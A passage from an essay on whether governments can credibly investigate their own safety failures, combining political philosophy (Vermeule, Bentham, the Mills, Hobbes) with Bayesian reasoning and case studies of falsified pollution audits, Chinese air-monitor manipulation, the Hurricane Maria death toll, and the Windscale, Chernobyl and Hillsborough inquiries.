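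Vermeule thinks it is often right to let officials judge their own cause, because impartiality competes with other things we want from institutions. One is expertise. An American federal judge rules on requests to remove her from a case for bias, partly because she already knows the case and a second judge would have to learn it. Another is independence. Congress sets its own pay because the delegates to the Constitutional Convention thought the alternatives were worse. If the states paid the members, the states would control them, and a president who paid them could buy their votes. A third is what eighteenth-century writers called energy, meaning the readiness to act. The president can pardon traitors even though he might be their accomplice because, as Alexander Hamilton argued, a quick offer of pardon can end a rebellion, and the chance may be lost in the week it takes to assemble the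 legislature.

Expertise and the ability to act quickly are both reasons to let a ministry judge the safety of its own reactor. Its engineers know the pipes, and if something is leaking they should close the valve that night rather than wait for a tribunal. It is harder for a ministry to appeal to independence, although a nuclear regulator might reasonably want to discipline its own inspectors without the minister's involvement.

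But none of this removes the conflict of interest. Vermeule argues that we should sometimes accept it because the alternatives are worse, and that designers should then look for other protections. His own examples include such protections. Congress can impeach a president who abuses pardons, and each house can expel its own members only by a two-thirds vote. For congressional pay, the delegates seem to have relied on voters to notice. Vermeule's best-known exception to the maxim therefore depends on public examination, which is what critics of governments ask for.

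Vermeule's examples also mostly concern powers, not facts. When Congress sets its own pay, it can't be wrong about what that pay is, but the ministry can be wrong about whether the reactor leaked. His case is stronger for medical boards and trial judges, who do find facts, but a higher court can usually review their findings.

Vermeule's argument leaves the premise almost entirely intact but changes what we should infer from it. The premise is a good reason to have someone other than the ministry conduct the final investigation, but a poor reason to stop the ministry from investigating first.

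### Whoever may declare criticism false can suppress true criticism

James Mill reached this step by considering a proposal to punish only unjust criticism and asking "who is to judge?" Nearly everyone agrees that just criticism should be free, but to ban the rest, somebody must decide which criticism is unjust. If the government decides, it will find that whatever embarrasses it is unjust. Mill thought the public could not choose wise men to do it either, because wisdom and honesty have no reliable outward marks, and people who need guidance are badly placed to choose their guides. He concluded that the law must permit all censure of the government, "just and unjust".

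He dealt with tone in the same way. English judges of his day said that discussion should be free but that they could punish it if it was "indecent", which in practice meant whatever the judge disliked. If the law allowed mild criticism and punished harsh criticism, people could discuss small evils but not large ones, because a harsh opinion of an institution, if true, means that the institution does great harm.

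Hobbes believed that a sovereign had to judge doctrines despite the argument against judging one's own cause. He published *Leviathan* just after the English civil wars, which he thought quarrels over doctrine had helped to cause. He reasoned that people act on their opinions, so whoever is responsible for keeping the peace must be able to judge which doctrines endanger it. Hobbes allowed subjects to sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land, before judges whom the sovereign appointed. But the sovereign decided what people could teach and publish, and Hobbes added that a doctrine contrary to peace cannot be true.

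That last claim might just about hold for a theory of when subjects may rebel, but it doesn't hold for a radiation reading, whose accuracy doesn't depend on how the public reacts. Hobbes's sovereign judges opinions by their effect on the peace, so he would have good reason to ban an accurate report of a leak if it might start a riot.

Bentham granted that a free press is dangerous and can lead to insurrection. He replied that power is dangerous too, and asked which danger is greater. His evidence was the United States, where he believed that forty years of open criticism had caused no disturbance. An 1821 footnote in his *On the Liberty of the Press, and Public Discussion* quotes a well-placed American who wrote that the government's opponents had attacked it furiously during the recent war, that it had prosecuted none of them for libel, and that people generally thought the government had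 come out stronger. This evidence is weak because Bentham overlooked the farmers of western Pennsylvania who took up arms against a whiskey tax in 1794, and because his unnamed informant seems to have been close to the government whose policy he was praising.

A better answer to Hobbes is a narrow exception for immediate danger. James Mill would have punished someone who handed out leaflets urging an angry mob to break up a trial, but not someone who wrote that the judge was corrupt, even if the mob read it. In *On Liberty* (1859), his son John Stuart Mill similarly argued that people may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a man who shouts it to an excited crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Such an exception addresses Hobbes's fear where it is most reasonable, and it doesn't require anyone to rule on whether the criticism is true.

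The premise needs correcting, because a ministry suppresses a criticism by declaring it false only if it can also jail the critic, sue her, dismiss her or lock up the evidence she needs. Niesen (2019), in *Speech, truth and liberty*, reports that in 1822 Bentham proposed to tell free governments from despotic ones by whether a citizen who publicly criticises the government has any more to fear than one who praises it. By that test, a reactor engineer who can expect promotion for praising the government and a transfer for criticising it is governed despotically at work, whatever rights the constitution grants.

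### Facts and opinions

Most of this argument was about opinions, but a complaint about safety is largely about facts. "The reactor leaked in March" is a statement of fact, while "the ministry is careless" is an opinion. Bentham and the two Mills all gave opinions more freedom than statements of fact.

Bentham distinguished vague abuse from specific accusations. He would never have punished abuse of a public official, however gross. He would have punished an accusation that an official did some particular disgraceful thing only if it was false and groundless and the critic had lied or been culpably rash. He would also have let the critic call the official as a witness and question him to prove the charge, as Thomas Cooper had hoped to do with President Adams. An editor's introduction to Bentham's *On the Liberty of the Press and Public Discussion* points out that his position is close to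 the rule in New York Times v. Sullivan, decided some 140 years later.

Bentham's own letter shows why he wanted to allow for honest mistakes. He told the Spaniards that there had been only one prosecution under the American Sedition Act and that it had failed. He had misunderstood a conversation with an American official, and had to correct himself in a footnote in 1821. A law that punished every factual error about a government would have punished him for this one, which he made while defending the press.

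James Mill also made an exception for facts. He would have punished people who accused an official of an act without "any appearance of ground". But he thought it useful to publish an accusation if there was even the slightest ground for suspicion, and he considered the loss of reputation enough punishment for a critic who overstated it. Niesen says that James Mill's theory gave false statements of fact no protection at all. That reading seems too harsh, because suspicions with slight grounds will often turn out to be false, and Mill explicitly protected them.

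The description does fit the young John Stuart Mill. In an 1825 article on libel law, he argued that we must tolerate false opinions for the sake of the true ones, since nobody can tell them apart in advance. He saw "no corresponding reason" to permit false statements of fact. Courts routinely decide questions of fact by weighing evidence.

*On Liberty* changed the reasons for protecting false opinions. James Mill had argued for protecting them because nobody can identify them beforehand. His son argued that they are worth hearing even when we can identify them. A false opinion may contain part of the truth. Even a wholly false one makes people remember why they believe the opposite, which keeps the true belief from becoming a dead dogma. He also worried less about ministers and more about neighbours who punish unusual opinions with disapproval, since he thought the case for a free press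 against corrupt governments was already won.

Niesen argues, against most interpreters, that Mill's change of mind did not extend to false facts. On this reading, *On Liberty* gives absolute protection to opinions and to interpretations and explanations of facts. It protects bare factual claims only as far as good opinions require, and it does not protect false ones at all. Niesen admits that an 1865 essay is awkward for this reading, because in it Mill accepted that the law should protect even a person who says that two and two make ten.

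The families' protection depends on which rule applies. Their claim that the leak made the children ill is an explanation of facts, so even Mill, as Niesen reads him, would protect it. But "the reactor leaked in March" is a statement of bare fact. Under the rule of 1825, a court could punish the families if that statement turned out to be wrong, and they could easily be wrong because the ministry has the readings. Bentham's rule would protect them unless they had lied or been reckless. Bentham's is the rule that fits the rest of the argument, because if we don't trust an interested government to say which opinions are false, we have no better reason to trust it about leaks.

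### Somebody has to have the last word

Letting a tribunal overturn the ministry's finding raises the question of who judges the tribunal. Hobbes wrote that setting a judge over the sovereign makes a new sovereign, who will need another judge, and so on without end. Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court used a milder version of this argument in 1816, when Virginia's courts objected that the federal courts would be ruling on their own powers. He replied that somebody must decide in the last resort, and that whoever holds that power may abuse it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron applies the point to constitutional courts, arguing that whoever has the last word is in effect ruling on the acceptability of their own view.

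Vermeule agrees with Waldron, and considers one way to avoid the problem. Congress and the Supreme Court could each interpret the constitution without being able to bind the other. He says that each would still be judging its own cause.

The regress is a serious objection to the idea that a perfectly disinterested system is possible. It is less serious for the families, for two reasons. First, Waldron uses "own cause" very broadly. Every judge prefers her own view, but a judge on the tribunal doesn't own a reactor, did not approve its maintenance and will not lose her job if it leaked. A court has a stake in whether it has too much power, but it usually has none in whether a pipe cracked in March. Second, replacing an interested judge with a less interested one is an improvement even if nobody can keep doing so for ever.

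The other reason is that "final" can describe either an order or an account of what happened. Someone must issue a final order, or the families will never receive their compensation and the operator will never know whether it may restart the plant. But no one needs to give a final account of what happened. Ten years after a court closes the case, a physicist can still publish a paper showing that the court was wrong. Locke left room for something like this near the end of the second treatise. He asked who shall judge whether a ruler has broken his trust and answered that "the people shall be judge", although he was thinking of revolution.

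There is also a practical difficulty, because governments set up the tribunals that judge them and can pack, underfund or abolish them. Vermeule cites evidence that American presidents usually control policy at supposedly independent agencies by the end of their first term, largely through appointments. He also cites Arizona, where in 2011 the governor and the state senate removed the head of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. His essay doesn't mention that the state's supreme court reinstated her within weeks. Independence can therefore survive an attack if another body is willing to defend it. It helps if the attack is public, since a governor would have far less to explain if the dismissal could be kept secret.

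The argument therefore supports a modest version of the conclusion that the government's finding should not be final. The final order should come from a body with as small a stake as possible, and that order should not prevent anyone from reopening the question of what happened.

### Open discussion corrects error better than any appointed judge

The weakest premise is that people will judge well if they hear all sides. James Mill thought it morally certain that the greater number would judge correctly when they heard all the conclusions with their evidence, "presented with equal care and with equal skill". He supported this with a page of quotations from famous men, including Locke, who said that truth would do well enough if left to shift for herself. Counting the great men who agreed is an odd way for Mill to argue, since he wanted people to weigh reasons for themselves.

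The conditions he sets matter more than the authorities he cites. The two sides must present their cases equally well, and the audience must have no motive to prefer the error. In a dispute about safety, both conditions often fail. The ministry has engineers, lawyers and a press office, while the families have only a local doctor. In other cases the critics have the advantage, because a frightening false story spreads faster than a dull correction. Fear and loyalty can also give people a motive to prefer an error. Popular falsehoods can last for years in countries with a free press, as the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism did.

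James Mill knew that false beliefs could persist. In his article's section on private reputation, he considers a man whom a court has cleared but whom the public still believes guilty. He says that either the public has evidence the court did not hear, or it is in a state of "gross ignorance and imbecility", for which the legislature is to blame because it failed to educate the public. He also complains at length that priests and aristocrats have taught people to despise harmless acts. These passages are hard to reconcile with moral certainty about what the greater number will conclude.

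He also took false alarms too lightly. He argued that it is far worse for people to think too well of their rulers than too badly, because undeserved trust protects bad governments. That may be true of corruption, but it is less obviously true of safety, where people who wrongly distrust a vaccine may catch the disease, and a government that closes a safe reactor may have to burn coal.

John Stuart Mill shared his father's confidence in 1825 but gave most of it up in *On Liberty*. He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and thought truth's advantage was that someone usually rediscovers it, perhaps after centuries. He conceded that open debate often makes partisans more stubborn, and said that the people it benefits are calmer bystanders who have no side. This claim is much more plausible than his father's, but a family deciding this year whether to move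 house can't wait for the truth to be rediscovered.

Unlike a newspaper, an appointed judge can order the ministry to hand over its readings, question witnesses under oath and sit until the court has heard everything. If a good tribunal finds the truth more reliably than the public does, James Mill's argument gives us no reason to keep the public discussion. Niesen similarly argues that any defence of free speech only as a means of producing true beliefs fails if a better means is found.

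The tribunal and the public do different jobs. Bentham's remark about the facts that a free press brings to a court is a more useful way to describe the public's role. A nurse who kept her own list of sick children might read about the hearing and come forward, or a retired welder might recognise the part number in the published report. The tribunal could not have summoned either of them because it did not know they existed. The premise therefore holds only if we drop the comparison between the public and a tribunal. Open discussion finds errors that an appointed judge would miss, but it leaves some questions unresolved for decades that a judge could settle.

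### A reason that does not need the public to be right

The case for free public examination can rest on more than truth. In *Free Speech and Praxis*, a thesis on nineteenth-century radicals, Steel (2001) distinguishes arguments for free speech based on truth, on liberty and on accountability. The accountability argument depends only on whether free speech makes officials behave better, which it may do even if the public is often mistaken.

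Hume argued similarly that the court's fear of rousing the people would restrain its ambition. An official who expects someone to check his figures has a reason to get them right, whether or not the checker is clever. But by the last edition of his essay, Hume was calling the unbounded liberty of the press one of the evils of a mixed government, though one for which he could find no suitable remedy.

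The American legal scholar Vincent Blasi gave the argument its modern form in *The Checking Value in First Amendment Theory* (1977), a few years after journalists helped to expose the Watergate scandal. He held that abuse of power by officials is an especially serious evil, because no private body can match a government's capacity for organised force, and that free speech is particularly valuable as a check on it. Blasi asked ordinary citizens only to keep a veto for when officials go too far, not to govern or to work out the truth about every policy.

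This view requires far less of the public than James Mill's did, but more of the critics. Blasi thought that modern governments are so large and secretive that only well-organised, well-financed professionals, not lone pamphleteers, can find out enough to stand up to them. The families by the reactor would need a newspaper that can pay a reporter for six months, or a laboratory that can test soil. These critics have owners and donors, so they also have a stake in what they judge. Their advantage over the ministry is that they can't make their finding the only one, as long as the ministry, the tribunal and rival newspapers remain free to answer them.

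## How much does a finding by an interested judge tell us?

Nearly everyone who might report on a reactor leak has some stake in the answer, including the newspapers and laboratories that check the ministry's figures. If the families ignored every interested judge, they would have almost no evidence. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far to trust such a judge if they have some idea of how often the judge errs in each direction.

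### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a thousand groups of families complain of leaks from a ministry's reactors and 400 of them are right, so a complaint has a 40% chance of being true before anyone reviews it. An independent reviewer upholds 80% of the true complaints and 10% of the false ones. The ministry, reviewing the same complaints, upholds 30% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

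| Finding | True complaints (of 400) | False complaints (of 600) | Chance that the complaint is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer rejects it | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| Ministry rejects it | 280 | 588 | 32% |
| Independent reviewer upholds it | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| Ministry upholds it | 120 | 12 | 91% |

The last column is the share of complaints in each row that are true. For example, 280 of the 868 complaints the ministry rejects are true, or about 32%.

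Families who thought a leak 40% likely should therefore lower their estimate only to 32% after the ministry clears itself, but to 13% after an independent clearance. Self-clearance is weak evidence because the ministry would probably have cleared itself either way. It does so in 70% of the cases where the reactor leaked and 98% of the cases where it didn't. If the ministry always cleared itself, its announcement would leave the families' estimate at 40%.

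An admission by the ministry is stronger evidence than an independent finding against it, because the ministry hardly ever admits to a leak that didn't happen. But this depends on the ministry upholding only 2% of false complaints. If it upheld 5%, its admissions would be right only 80% of the time, slightly less often than the independent reviewer's findings. That could happen if a new minister were happy to blame her predecessor, or if officials wanted an excuse to dismiss a contractor. An admission is strong evidence when it harms the people who make it. Such admissions are also rare, and the ministry in the example admits to only 120 of the 400 real leaks.

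The calculation changes if the ministry admits small faults to hide large ones. Suppose it never admits to a leak but apologises for a late inspection in 30% of the cases where the reactor leaked and 15% of the cases where it didn't. It then makes 210 apologies, 120 of them in cases where there was a leak. The families should now think a leak 57% likely, even though the ministry has just denied one. But if they take the apology as a sign of candour and trust the denial as they would an independent clearance, their estimate will fall to 13%. The apology is good evidence that the inspection was late. How it should change their estimate of a leak depends on when the ministry tends to apologise, which they are unlikely to know.

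### When silence gives a party away

The ministry might decline to publish its readings instead of announcing a finding. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people trying to influence the decision. In their model, the interested parties can withhold information, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they provide. Milgrom and Roberts found that a single interested party can be enough.

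Suppose a ministry has a radiation reading from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), with all five equally likely. It can't forge the reading, and everyone knows that it has one and wants it to look low. A ministry with a 1 will publish it. People then know that a silent ministry has at least a 2, so a ministry with a 2 will also publish, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 4. Only a ministry with a 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, so people can infer from silence that the reading is a 5.

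This argument fails if outsiders don't know what evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the gauge was broken and the ministry has no reading. A silent ministry may then have nothing to publish, and someone who works out the odds will expect a reading of about 3.4. A ministry with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 4 or a 5 does better to keep quiet and let people think the gauge may have broken. If people are 90% sure that the gauge worked, they will expect a reading of about 4.3 from a silent ministry, and only a ministry with a 5 stays silent.

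Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defined what it means for an audience to expect an interested party to have more evidence, and proved in general that such an audience will be more sceptical of whatever that party discloses. So a list of the ministry's gauges and inspection dates would help the families, even without any readings, because they could see what was missing.

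The argument also depends on the audience thinking strategically. A busy reader may not notice that a report on the reactor leaves out March. Competition can help, since the families' doctor would gladly point out the gap. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to serve those parties. If the ministry's only rival is a union that fears for its members' jobs, both may prefer not to mention March.

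Finally, Vaccari (2023) points out that the result holds only if the parties are well informed and would lose more than they gain by misreporting. A ministry that owns the only gauge often has little to lose. To find out how often interested judges misreport, someone has to measure the same thing independently.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor that each factory chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to new rules. These plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers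 picked at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers'. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at some plants under the old rules for comparison.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of plants over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that the plant complied. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

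We can use these averages to roughly repeat the reactor calculation with real numbers. Under the old rules, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. If we assume auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, about 34% of the readings they passed were over the limit. The regulator could therefore learn little more from a pass than the families could from the ministry's denial. Under the new rules, the chance of a violation was a little under 40% overall and about 8% given a pass.

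The auditors' inability to measure pollution accurately can't explain most of the underreporting. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them. Differences in definition can't explain it either, because the auditors and the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of each other.

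Low fees are a better alternative explanation, but only a partial one. Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what a proper one cost. The new fee was 45,000. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements and made up the results. Saving money doesn't explain why the numbers they wrote down tended to suit the client, since any number would have saved as much.

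The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors, because the researchers introduced the repeat visits and the higher fee at the same time. Reported pollution at these plants also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Paying auditors from a central fund might therefore achieve much less without the checks, whether they audit factories or AI companies. Even with all these changes, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

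The plants cut pollution in response to the more honest audits. About six months after the last visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

### Official air readings in China

Gujarat's auditors were private firms, but in China, city governments measured their own air. They reported the results to the central government, which used the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100, to assess local officials. In the late 2000s, a city needed more than 85% of its days to be blue-sky days for full marks on air quality, and good marks helped its leaders win promotion.

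*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang 2014) examined the daily figures for 2001 to 2010. Nobody can control a city's air precisely enough to stop just short of the cut-off, so honest readings should be about as common just above it as just below. In about half of the 113 cities, readings for PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, bunched below the cut-off and abruptly became less common above it. There was no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue.

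This pattern suggests a motive, because a badly maintained monitor would give wrong readings but would not cause an abrupt change at the number that earns officials their marks. Suspicious readings were also more common on days with good visibility, when a false figure was harder to notice. Cities could legitimately gain blue-sky days by temporarily banning cars or closing factories, but that should not produce a sharp break at the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang still called their evidence suggestive, because they had no independent measurements to compare with the official ones.

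A few years later, the central government automated the monitors, so readings went to Beijing every hour instead of passing through local officials first. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch in 123 cities, which automated on different dates. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level after the switch, and stayed up. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had probably not changed. Separate analyses of 74 cities found statistically significant underreporting in 33 of them.

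The PM10 instruments were the same before and after, which rules out the simplest kind of incapacity, but the rules for calculating an average had changed. A daily figure now required 20 hours of readings instead of 12, and a monthly figure required 27 days instead of 5. Under the old rules, cities could leave out many readings. If the omissions had been random, the average would have stayed about the same, so the jump suggests that the missing hours were dirtier than the rest. Officials may have chosen those hours, or the machines may have failed more often in bad air. Poorer cities underreported more, which could reflect either weaker staff or a stronger wish to protect local industry.

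The false readings probably affected how people protected themselves. After pollution monitoring was automated, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20%, according to a University of Chicago summary of Greenstone and colleagues' work. Publicity about pollution accompanied the new system and may have caused some of these increases.

Officials in at least one city tampered with the monitors after the switch. Caixin Global (2017) reported that police in Xi'an had arrested five environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other acts of sabotage. Such tampering is deliberate, but we can't infer from one set of arrests how common it was.

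In 2016 the central government tried another remedy, transferring the monitoring stations from the cities to six private firms that it selected and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that cities then began giving other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had awarded its firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite data showed no improvement.

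The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion. Cities with leaders aged 58 or over, who were too old for one, showed no effect. Neither incapacity nor a change of definition would depend on the leader's age, so this is better evidence of motive than the jump that came with automation. In Gujarat, and in a 2024 experiment by Marion and West that Fisman and colleagues cite, researchers varied who hired the monitor. The Chinese cities could no longer hire the monitor, so they gave it other contracts instead.

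### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and for months the government put the death toll at 64. By December the *New York Times* had examined the island's death records and found 1,052 more deaths than usual in the 42 days after the storm, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hurricane Maria death toll in Puerto Rico could exceed 4,000*. In May 2018, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, by Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, used a survey of more than 3,000 households to estimate 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths, which the researchers scaled up to the whole island.

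The government had meanwhile commissioned a George Washington University study that used Puerto Rico's own records. Its summary, reprinted by Latino Rebels, gives an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. Axios (2018) reported that the governor adopted that figure as the official toll in August 2018.

Much of the gap between 64 and 2,975 comes from a difference in definition. The first figure included only deaths that officials had attributed to the hurricane. The second covers excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times. It would include a dialysis patient who died because the power failed, even if her death certificate mentioned only her kidneys. Kishore and Marqués reported that delayed or interrupted medical care accounted for a third of the deaths in their survey. The George Washington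 researchers, quoted in Fortune (2018), also said that the official figure was low mainly because of the conventions for attributing deaths.

A lack of training and procedures lowered the count further. The researchers found that nobody had trained the island's doctors to certify deaths after a disaster, according to the Associated Press. A later paper, *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, reports that before the storm Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal protocol for recording such deaths. An honest official with no stake in the result could therefore have reached a figure near 64.

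The government's secrecy is harder to explain innocently. In December 2017 it stopped sharing its data on hurricane deaths, and it refused the survey team's request for access. Outsiders knew that the death records existed, so withholding them ought to make people suspicious. The government also spent months denying that there was a problem with the count, according to BuzzFeed News' *Puerto Rico Changed The Hurricane Maria Death Toll*. Yet after the survey came out, a senior official told Good Morning America that the government had "always expected the number to be higher", which would mean that it had let a figure it did not believe stand for months.

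Accepting a finding against oneself is normally strong evidence, but the government accepted the figure of 2,975 only after journalists had published much of the case, when another denial would have convinced few people. Accepting it in October 2017 would have been stronger evidence of the government's candour. The support for the figure itself comes from the records and the researchers' methods.

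Those methods had critics too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for about 1,100 deaths, which is still about 17 times the original official count. It also complained that the George Washington team had publicised only the larger of two estimates. The larger one allowed for people leaving the island after the storm. That seems the right choice, because ignoring their departure makes the expected number of deaths too high and the storm's toll too low. A later review of the competing estimates, which also allowed for people leaving, suggested between 3,000 and 3,500 deaths.

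## What happened when governments investigated their own safety failures?

Trials like the one in Gujarat can measure how often assessors with a stake in the result misreport, but they don't trace a false finding from the first interview to the final announcement. Public inquiries sometimes do, because they obtain the drafts, letters and legal advice that an earlier investigator saw or should have seen. Four cases are well documented. A British reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, and a Soviet one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, killed 97 people. From 2015 the Australian government used a faulty calculation to demand money from people who had received welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt.

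| Case | First investigators | Who set the investigation up | First public account | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Four scientists and engineers with ties to the reactor's operator | The operator, with the prime minister's approval | A shortened version, within a month | Full report public in 1988 |
| Chernobyl | A Soviet government commission | The Soviet government | A report that mainly blamed the operators, after four months | In 1992 an international group put more weight on the reactor's design |
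| Hillsborough | A judge, using evidence gathered by a second police force | The British government | A report that faulted the police, after four months | In 2012 a panel revealed how many police statements had changed; in 2016 a jury found unlawful killing |
| Robodebt | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | The Ombudsman, after many complaints | A report that left out doubts about legality, after three months | In 2023 a Royal Commission found that officials had withheld legal advice |

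### The Windscale fire

The two Windscale reactors made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Their cores were stacks of graphite, which stored energy as neutrons knocked its atoms out of place, so the operators periodically heated the graphite to release the energy in a controlled way. In October 1957 they started a second heating because they thought the first had stalled. Two days later they found uranium burning in the core of one reactor. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the authorities poured away milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres.

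The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactors and chose the investigators. When an MP asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to consider an independent committee, Macmillan answered that the Authority had already appointed a committee with his approval (Hansard, 1957). Its chairman, Sir William Penney, was a member of the Authority and had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb. A second member was deputy director of the Authority's research laboratory, and the other two were professors on its panel of engineering consultants. The committee's secretary was also the Authority's secretary, according to The National Archives.

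The committee had very little independence, yet its report was candid. In nine days it interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It concluded that the operators had started the second heating too soon and applied it too fast. But it also found that the instruments were not placed to show the hottest part of the core, and it criticised the lack of detailed written instructions and how the Authority had organised the work. That November, an interviewer asked Penney on film whether man or gear had failed, and he answered "It was both" (Reuters, 1957).

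The report was probably candid because it was meant for internal use. Macmillan told Parliament that the committee had written it to help the Authority manage Windscale. The Authority had a second reactor of the same design, and a flattering report would have done little to help engineers decide whether to run it. Secrecy may also have helped, since the witnesses were talking to colleagues rather than to newspapers.

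Macmillan, not Penney, decided what the public would read. On 8 November he published a White Paper, a government statement to Parliament, with a less technical version of the committee's account. He told MPs he was anxious to give them "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). In his diary he had praised the report's honesty but worried that publishing it might put the US Congress off sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. The White Paper got the main causes right but did not give an outside engineer enough detail to check the committee's reasoning.

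In 1986 another MP asked when the government had published the full report, and a minister referred him to the White Papers (Hansard, 1986). The report became public in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government records after thirty years. In 1983, before its release, John Urquhart, a researcher outside the government, pointed out that the official estimate of cancers had left out polonium, which the reactor also made for bombs. The government's radiation experts then raised their estimate.

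### Chernobyl

The Soviet investigators had more to lose by being candid, because the country was still running more than a dozen reactors of the type that had exploded.

The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after losing its steam. They let the reactor's power fall too low, and to raise it again they pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The reactor's design made this very dangerous. Unlike in most reactors, the reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water and the graphite in the core kept the reaction going without the water. The rods also had graphite sections at their ends. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods went in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly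 sped up the reaction there and probably helped to destroy the reactor.

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the Chernobyl accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its paper, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), drew on the conclusions of the Soviet government's own commission. According to a history in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the Soviet experts admitted that the reaction sped up when water turned to steam, but held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have caused a disaster.

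The IAEA's safety advisory group (INSAG) largely adopted this account in its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which it prepared with the Soviet experts. The group's foreign members did not answer to Moscow but depended on it for evidence. Western nuclear officials also had reasons to like the conclusion, since an accident that required reckless Soviet operators was unlikely to happen at their own plants. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison, of which he served about three.

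The correction began inside the Soviet state in 1991, when a commission of the nuclear safety regulator, which had not designed the reactor, reassessed the causes. INSAG then revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, and printed the Soviet reassessment as an annex. The revised account put much more weight on the control rods and other design faults. Engineers had noticed the effect of the rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers had not made the changes they promised. Several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule in force at the time.

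INSAG-7 does not clear the operators, although it is sometimes described as doing so. The IAEA says that the group stood by its general conclusions of 1986, and the operators had still put the reactor into a dangerous state. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary, blames both a flawed design and inadequately trained staff. Dyatlov thought even the revised account was wrong. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that it repeated a mistake about the flow of cooling water that he had reported to the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor, but other engineers can check his claim about cooling water without trusting him.

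### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989, South Yorkshire Police were in charge of the crowd at a match between Liverpool and Nottingham Forest. Officers opened an exit gate to relieve a crush outside the turnstiles, and Liverpool fans walked through a tunnel into two fenced pens that were already full. The match commander told football officials that the fans had forced the gate. He later admitted this was a lie, according to the IOPC, the watchdog that investigates the police in England and Wales.

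Within two days of the Hillsborough disaster, the government appointed an independent judge, Lord Justice Taylor, to investigate. In August 1989 he concluded that police control had failed and that the fans' behaviour had played no part in the disaster. He had reached the right answer in less than four months, but other official bodies did not build on it. In 1990 the chief prosecutor decided not to charge anyone. In 1991 an inquest jury returned verdicts of accidental death. The coroner had refused to consider anything that happened after 3.15 pm, on the ground that all the victims were beyond help by then. Later in the decade another judge, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, learned that the police had edited officers' statements but decided that there had been no malpractice.

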